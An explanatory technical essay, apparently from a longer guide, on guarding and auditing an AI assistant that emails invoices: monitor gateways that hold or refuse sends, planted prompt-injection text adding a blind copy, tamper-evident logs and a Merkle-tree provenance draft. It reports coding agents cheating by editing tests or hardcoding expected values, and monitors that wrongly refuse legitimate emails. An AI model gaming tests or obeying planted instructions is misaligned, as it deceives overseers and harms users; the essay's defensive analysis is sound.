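These figures come from different systems and machines, but even their sum is under 30 milliseconds, a delay nobody would notice when sending an email. A model judge adds far more, often seconds, and waiting for Maria's approval takes as long as she needs to read the message.

Wrongly refused emails are a more serious problem. Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven harmful calls agents made in banking tests, but it also refused a legitimate payment to a first-time recipient. Maria's first email to a new accountant could fail for the same reason, so the gateway should ask her about a new recipient she has named instead of refusing the email. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the gate reduced completed harmless runs from 104 to 100 of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other. When some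 of the monitor's records were missing and it blocked every case it couldn't decide, the completion rate fell to 76.7%. A gateway that blocks emails when evidence is missing is only practical if the other components supply that evidence reliably.

Holding an uncertain action can work much better than refusing it at once. Hempel and colleagues let the agent continue with a temporary result while the monitor holds the action. A model or a person decides later, after seeing more of the agent's behaviour. On AgentDojo, agents completed 42.7% of harmless tasks when the monitor refused every action that the fixed policy couldn't approve, and 85.1% when it held those actions instead, about the same as with no protection. Attacks succeeded 2.7% of the time with holding and 47.0% without protection. Refusing the actions at once was no safer than holding them, within the variation between runs.

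Email suits this approach because an assistant rarely needs an immediate answer from the recipient. The gateway can report that the email is waiting, and the assistant can get on with other work. The gateway must not report that the email has been sent, or the assistant may wrongly tell Maria that Omar has his invoice.

When the gateway refuses an email, a specific reason helps the agent recover. Xu and colleagues tested 100 tasks in which an attack had led to a refusal. Agents safely completed 9 of them after a bare refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they also used that feedback to plan again. For the email with the blind copy, the gateway could return the reason that the instruction permits no copied recipients. The assistant could then remove the address and send Omar the invoice without involving Maria.

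## Showing afterwards which instruction led to an email

Suppose the covering note promising early payment does go out. Omar passes the promise on to Northwind, and a month later Maria says she never agreed to it. An investigator then has to work from records. Omar's copy of the email shows what he received, but not whether Maria asked for the promise, approved it or never saw it.

### The records an investigator needs

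The investigator starts by matching the email's digest to one of the gateway's entries, which contains the identifier of an intent record. If every component includes the same identifier in its own entries, a search for that identifier returns the history of the whole task.

| Time | Entry | Written by | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | Maria's intent record | Application's server | What she asked for |
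| 09:14:06 | The limits, and the versions of the software and policy behind them | Application's server | How the software interpreted her words |
| 09:14:20 | The digest of each message an agent opened | Gateway | What the agents could have read |
| 09:14:31 | Omar's contact entry and who created it | Gateway | Where the address came from |
| 09:16:00 | Delegation to the sub-agent | Authorisation server | Who had authority to send |
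| 09:17:10 | The note, and a list of everything in the sub-agent's input | Agent program | Where the promise could have come from |
| 09:18:00 | Delegation to the mail agent | Authorisation server | Who had authority to send |
| 09:18:05 | The email in its fixed form, and the result of each check | Gateway | Why the gateway allowed or held it |
| 09:19:30 | Maria's signed approval and the text on her screen | Gateway, with her device's signature | What she accepted |
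| 09:19:31 | The outgoing email's digest and the mail provider's receipt | Gateway | What went out |

If the approval entry contains Maria's signature over the digest of this email, she authorised the promise, even if she has since forgotten it. If the approval log is complete and has no such entry, the email went beyond her instruction, and the gateway's results show which check failed to stop it.

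The log should also include refused requests, because a refused request to send a copy to billing@northwind-pay.example would suggest that planted text had influenced an agent during the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. It gives the operator of the software that coordinates the agents responsibility for keeping the records consistent across organisations.

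A log entry is of little use if it omits the details of the action. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct what happened. An entry reading "send_email, succeeded" would have the same defect. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could even trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

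### What the records can settle

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An auditor can't test that statement as worded, so Zhao and colleagues narrow it to a claim about one month and one version of a policy. Under the policy, every outgoing email with an attachment needs a grant from the authorisation server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's digest, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The auditor tests this claim by comparing the agent's log with those of the authorisation server and the mail gateway.

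| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| The agent's settings include an approval step, but there are no records of what it sent | Undecidable |
| All three logs agree on an email, and a user approved the grant first | This email complied |
| The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email broke the policy, so the claim is false |
| The server's log for the relevant hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
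| The gateway recorded four emails and the agent's signed log only three | Undecidable for the fourth, because a person may have used the same account |

It is much easier for an investigator to show that Maria approved one particular email than to show that her assistant never sent anything she hadn't asked for. A single unrequested email would disprove the second claim, but proving it requires evidence that the records include every email the assistant sent.

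The firm's policy would not have settled Maria's dispute, because its grants cover the recipient and attachment but not the text. An email promising early payment could comply with the policy.

### The intent_chain draft

The gateway's log shows what was sent, but an investigator may also need to know which agent wrote the promise. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signed history of content for this purpose. In this draft, "intent" means the history of what agents produced and how filters changed it, not what the user wanted.

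Every agent or filter that handles the content adds an entry to a registry, which is a log that accepts additions only. Each entry contains:

- the type of step, which is "deterministic" for a fixed rule and "non_deterministic" for a model
- the identity of the agent or filter
- a digest of its input and a digest of its output
- the time
- a digest of the entry itself, and a signature over that digest

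```
intent_digest = SHA-256(entry without its digest and signature)
intent_sig    = Sign(private key of the agent or filter, intent_digest)
```

Signing the input and output together makes it hard to shift blame. If the sub-agent's operator falsely claims that a later filter added the promise, the sub-agent's signed output digest will match the note containing the promise. When a fixed rule produced the output, the entry also identifies the rule, so an investigator can rerun it and compare the results.

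The entries are too large for an access token, so the token carries only a summary of them called a Merkle root. The root is the top of a Merkle tree, which software builds by hashing the entries' digests in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single value remains. Whenever an agent exchanges its token for a new one, the authorisation server recomputes the root and signs it as part of the new token.

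Merkle trees already protect the public logs of website certificates, under a system called Certificate Transparency. They scale well to large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 kilobytes.

A service that receives the token usually checks only the token's signature and that a root is present. Krishnan and colleagues reserve full verification for high-risk requests and for investigations, where it has six steps:

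1. Take the root from an archived copy of the token and fetch the session's entries from the registry.
2. Rebuild the tree and compare its root with the one in the token.
3. Verify the signature on every entry.
4. Check that each entry's output digest equals the next entry's input digest.
5. Run the fixed rules again and compare their outputs with the recorded digests.
6. Use any failure to locate the fault.

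The registry must not store tokens, so somebody else has to archive them. It also holds digests instead of content, so the fifth step works only if somebody has kept the text.

### A tree with four entries

Suppose the registry holds these entries when the mail agent receives its token at 09:18:00. The two-digit numbers stand in for real digests.

| Entry | Input | Output | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
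| 1. Assistant | Maria's sentence | A request for a note, with the invoice | 12 |
| 2. Sub-agent | That request and the invoice | The note with the promise | 47 |
| 3. Link remover, a fixed rule | The note | The same note, which had no links | 81 |
| 4. Content filter, a model | The note | The same note | 30 |

This example replaces SHA-256 with a calculation that anyone can check by hand, though it provides no security. It combines two digests by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits of the sum.

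```
entries 1 and 2:  3×12 + 7×47 = 365  ->  65
entries 3 and 4:  3×81 + 7×30 = 453  ->  53
root:             3×65 + 7×53 = 566  ->  66
```

The mail agent's token therefore contains the root 66. Later, somebody with access to the registry tries to clear the sub-agent of blame by replacing its output digest with the digest of a harmless note. This changes the digest of entry 2 from 47 to 26.

```
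entries 1 and 2:  3×12 + 7×26 = 218  ->  18
entries 3 and 4:  unchanged          ->  53
root:             3×18 + 7×53 = 425  ->  25
```

The rebuilt root is 25, but the archived token still contains 66. The sub-agent's signature also fails, because it covers the old digest. To detect this, the verifier has to recompute the digest from the entry's fields, since a stored copy of the old digest would still match the signature. The link to entry 3 fails too, because the link remover recorded the original note as its input.

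A forger with more keys can make some of these checks pass.

| What the forger can do | Root | Signatures | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the registry | Fails | Fail | Fail |
| Also sign as the sub-agent | Fails | Pass | Fail |
| Also sign as both filters, so that the content filter seems to have added the promise | Fails | Pass | Pass |
| Also replace the archived token with a validly signed one containing the new root | Passes | Pass | Pass |

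The draft treats the agent named in a faulty entry as the one responsible. In the table's first row that would be wrong, because the sub-agent's entry was accurate until somebody else changed it.

The tree also lets an investigator verify one entry without seeing the others. To check entry 2, the investigator gets the entry's contents and the numbers 12 and 53 from the registry. The investigator then computes the entry's digest, combines it with 12, combines the result with 53, and compares the answer with the root.

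### Gaps in the draft

The server computes the root in the mail agent's token before the agent submits the email, so the root can't cover that email. The gateway's own entry has to cover it instead. The token also has no field for the number of entries its root covers. If the session continued after the server computed the root, a tree built from all the session's entries will have a different root, even if nobody has tampered with them. The investigator may have to rebuild the tree one entry at a time until its root matches the one in the token.

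Developers could also build incompatible trees. For six entries, the draft's diagram groups the first three and the last three, while its sample code combines the first four and then adds the last two, so the same log gets different roots. A tree of four entries avoids the problem.

The rule that each output must equal the next input is a more serious limitation for email. It suits text passing through a series of filters, but Maria's email combines an address from her contacts, a file from Northwind and a note from the sub-agent, so no single earlier output equals all of it. If the sub-agent looks up the messages about the delivery charge while writing, its input also includes text that the assistant never supplied. An entry that omitted those messages would pass the check, but an accurate entry would break the link, and an investigator tracing the draft would conclude that somebody had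 changed the content without recording it.

A graph fits better, because one item can have several sources. Surapani and colleagues point to PROV, a W3C vocabulary for recording where things came from. Its relations could describe the email like this:

```
email      wasDerivedFrom    note, invoice, contact entry
note       wasGeneratedBy    writing step
writing    used              request, invoice, delivery-charge messages
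sub-agent  actedOnBehalfOf   assistant
assistant  actedOnBehalfOf   Maria
```

A task with dozens of tool calls and thousands of retrieved documents produces a large graph that is slow to search, so a developer might record full detail only for emails that leave the company.

Neither a chain nor a graph tests whether the email's content matches the user's wishes. The note with the promise passes all six of the draft's steps if every component recorded its work accurately. The draft's sample policies can require that a filter ran, but not that its result was correct. To check the result, the investigator still needs Maria's original sentence, and the chain contains at most a digest of it.

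Krishnan and colleagues posted version 00 of the proposal in March 2026, and it expired on 19 September with no sign of a successor. The companion draft on delegation by Prasad and colleagues had already reached version 05 by late April.

### Missing and false entries

A signature or Merkle tree protects only the entries in the log. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident agent logs, lists completeness as a non-goal. It guarantees that nobody can alter recorded events unnoticed, but not that every event is recorded.

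Log entries can go missing even when nobody is dishonest. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined logs written by the harness, the program that runs a coding agent's tool calls. One widely used harness, SWE-agent, rejects a reply if the model requests several tool calls at once, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, although each record looked complete.

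Dai and colleagues also made a harness record false entries in its log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The harness protected the log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digest of the one before. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it over the false entries. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

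Even careful readers of a log often miss that it has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one small change to a copy of each of 115 records. The model that best distinguished the altered copies from the originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% and 10%.

A separate record kept by another program worked much better. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes the harness started, and checked this record and the harness's own log against each other. On runs for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. Their log also matched the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls. An attacker who knew the rules could still get a false entry past the original check by repeating a genuine sentence,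 but a small fix stopped this.

These tests used short coding tasks, but the same principle applies to Maria's emails. Comparing the agent program's log with the gateway's can reveal a false entry by the program, and comparing the gateway's log with her mail provider's can reveal a false entry by the gateway. These comparisons are much weaker if one company runs all three systems, and they can't reveal an email sent by a route that none of the systems records.

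A dishonest log keeper might keep two versions of a log, each with valid signatures and a valid tree, and show Maria one and the investigator the other. Certificate Transparency counters this with consistency proofs, which show that a later tree extends an earlier one. These proofs work only if outsiders have kept earlier roots to compare, so the gateway should regularly send its latest root to someone its operator doesn't control.

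Outside copies also limit the damage from a stolen key. A thief who takes the sub-agent's key in the afternoon can validly sign an entry dated 09:17 that morning, but the entry won't be in a root that an outside party received at 09:20. Revoking the key doesn't identify which entries the thief signed, so an investigator needs these independent times to separate earlier entries from later ones. The times don't help if the thief had the key before 09:17.

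### Reasons the agent gives

A log of an agent's actions doesn't show why it took them. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano et al., 2026) describes a harness that makes a coding agent declare its purpose before every shell command. The agent must choose one of seven types, such as "collect-info", "verify" or "change-state", and write a reason of at least 20 characters. The harness then runs the command, compares the files before and after, and records a contradiction if, for example, a command declared read-only changed a file. It stores its journal where the agent can't edit it.

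One experiment tested two models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In 49 of 400 completed runs, the agent cheated, either by changing the tests or by tailoring its code to the faulty ones.

| Model | Cheating runs | Reason disclosed the cheating | Declared type contradicted by the effects | Neither |
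|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 31 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 49 | 44 (90%) | 3 | 5 |

In all 44 exposed runs, the agent had stated the cheating in its own reasons. One wrote, for example, that it would hardcode the expected values to pass the tests. The comparison with observed effects exposed no additional runs, partly because agents mostly edited code through file tools. The harness assigns the type itself for those tools, so there was no declaration to contradict. The 90% therefore shows that these two models were usually candid when asked, but not that the harness would catch an agent that hid its purpose.

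The same method could help with email. The gateway could require an agent to give a reason each time it opened a message or submitted a draft. If the sub-agent gave the reason "write a covering note for the invoice" and then opened the messages about the delivery charge, the investigator could start with that mismatch. If it wrote "Maria wants to keep Northwind happy by paying early", the investigator would learn where the promise might have come from, but the sentence would not be evidence of what Maria wanted. The log should keep these reasons separate from the facts that the gateway recorded itself.

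### Private mail in a permanent log

The records that help settle a dispute can also expose the people in them. Replacing the text with digests gives less protection than it seems to. Someone who suspects that Maria's sentence has the form "Find X's latest invoice and email it to our accountant, Y" could hash it with every combination of 5,000 company names and 1,000 first names and look for a match. An ordinary computer can hash those five million sentences in seconds.

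Krishnan and colleagues recommend mixing a random value into short content before hashing it, as Maria's intent record does. But in their chain, one agent's output digest has to equal the next agent's input digest, so both agents need the same random value. The draft doesn't specify how they should share it.

Nobody can read the note a month later from its digest alone, so the text has to be stored somewhere. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log, with its retrieved personal data and token details, is a valuable target for attackers. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets the log's owner disclose them one at a time. Maria could then show an investigator the approved note without revealing her other mail. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed to decide the claim in the independent log, and limiting who can access them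 and how long the operator keeps them. For most disputes about email, the gateway needs to keep only each inbox message's identifier and digest, not a second copy of its text.

Deletion is harder to reconcile with a log that nobody can alter. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can oblige a company to erase personal data, and Maria's log contains data about her, Omar and people at Northwind. A developer can keep the text outside the permanent log and encrypt each item with its own key. Destroying the key makes the text unreadable, and destroying the random value as well prevents anyone from using the remaining digest to check guesses at the text. The Merkle tree still verifies because the digest hasn't changed. However, the digest may still legally count as personal data, and times and account names in the log may also identify people.

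After such a deletion, somebody else who kept a copy of the note and the random value can still use the log to confirm the copy. The application could give Maria a copy of each intent record and approval for this purpose.

Some operators must also keep logs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao and colleagues, this applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Surapani and colleagues stress that the Act requires traceability without prescribing how to achieve it. An assistant that emails invoices would probably not count as high-risk. For an ordinary assistant like this, the operator can keep the text for the period in which disputes usually arise, then delete it.

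### What Omar can check

Omar has none of these logs. The main evidence in the email itself is a DKIM signature, which his mail provider normally checks on arrival. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) defines it as a way for a domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message, and separates the signer's identity from the supposed author's. A valid signature shows that Maria's mail domain signed the message and that nobody has since changed the parts it covers. It contains nothing about her instruction, so the note with the promise and the note without it would both pass the check.

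Several proposals would add information about the sender, but none lets Omar verify that Maria authorised the text.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DKIM2 | The delivery addresses used at each step, and a signed record of the domains that handled the message | IETF working-group draft, version 09, November 2026 |
| Agent-of and Agent-attribution headers | A statement that an agent sent the email, and the people responsible for the agent | Individual experimental draft, June 2026 |
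| Hardware attestation | Evidence that the sending system had access to a particular security chip or key | Individual experimental draft, expired 31 October 2026 |

DKIM2 is the most developed option. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana designed it partly to expose mail that somebody has captured and resent to other people (*DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, 2026). An investigator could use its signed delivery addresses to confirm where a server sent a copy, but not why the server sent it.

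The Agent-of header comes closest to answering Omar's question. In *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, Chuang and Gustafsson (2026) propose that an agent's email name the humans responsible for it, so that a recipient knows whom to contact. The receiving system must check that a DKIM signature covers the header and fits the responsible person's domain. Even if both checks pass, they describe the header as only a claim by the sender. The machine-readable version could in principle carry a reference to an approval, but the draft doesn't define one.

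*Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026) proposes requiring a separate physical chip for each top-tier agent identity, which would make it expensive for spammers to create large numbers of them. The attestation is evidence about the hardware, not about who wrote the email, and a hijacked assistant on Maria's computer would have the same chip. *Structured Email and AI Agents*, an August 2025 discussion on an IETF mailing list, raised the simpler idea of using email's long-standing Sender header to mark an agent that sends for somebody else. One vendor, MultiMail, advertises its own signed header containing an approval reference and a digest of the message body, but Omar can use the reference only if he can look up the approval and trusts the company that recorded it.

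A gateway could offer such a lookup without revealing Maria's instruction. Omar's mail program would send the gateway the email's digest, and the gateway would return a signed statement that Maria had approved that exact email. Without a standard for this, Omar's best way to check a surprising promise is to phone Maria on a number he already has.

### Whether Maria understood what she approved

Even if the investigator finds a valid approval, Maria may say that she never meant to promise anything. Non-repudiation prevents someone from credibly denying an action, and Surapani and colleagues distinguish two levels of it. Key-holder non-repudiation requires proof that the holder of a private key made a signature, which existing cryptography can provide. Intent non-repudiation also requires proof that a person understood and intended the specific result, which nobody has a way to provide.

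For Maria's email, a passkey signature proves that her key signed the digest, after a fingerprint or PIN check if the gateway required one. The stored display is evidence that the promise was on the screen, if the software that recorded it was working properly. None of this proves that she read the promise, or that nobody else knew her PIN.

Zhao and colleagues reach the same limit in the case of the firm, where even complete records can't show what the approver understood. A better signature algorithm wouldn't change this, but other evidence can make one explanation more likely. If Maria corrected a word in the sentence about early payment before approving the email, she almost certainly read that sentence. If she approved a long email one second after it appeared, she probably didn't read it all. Recording how long she looked at each email would mean collecting even more data about her,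 so a developer might do it only for emails that make promises or disclose sensitive information.

The user's approval can count as authorisation even if she was careless, just as a signature on an unread contract usually binds the person who signed it. Her misunderstanding matters more if the screen hid the promise in the email or described it wrongly, because she then approved something other than the email that went out. The stored record of what the screen displayed could show this.
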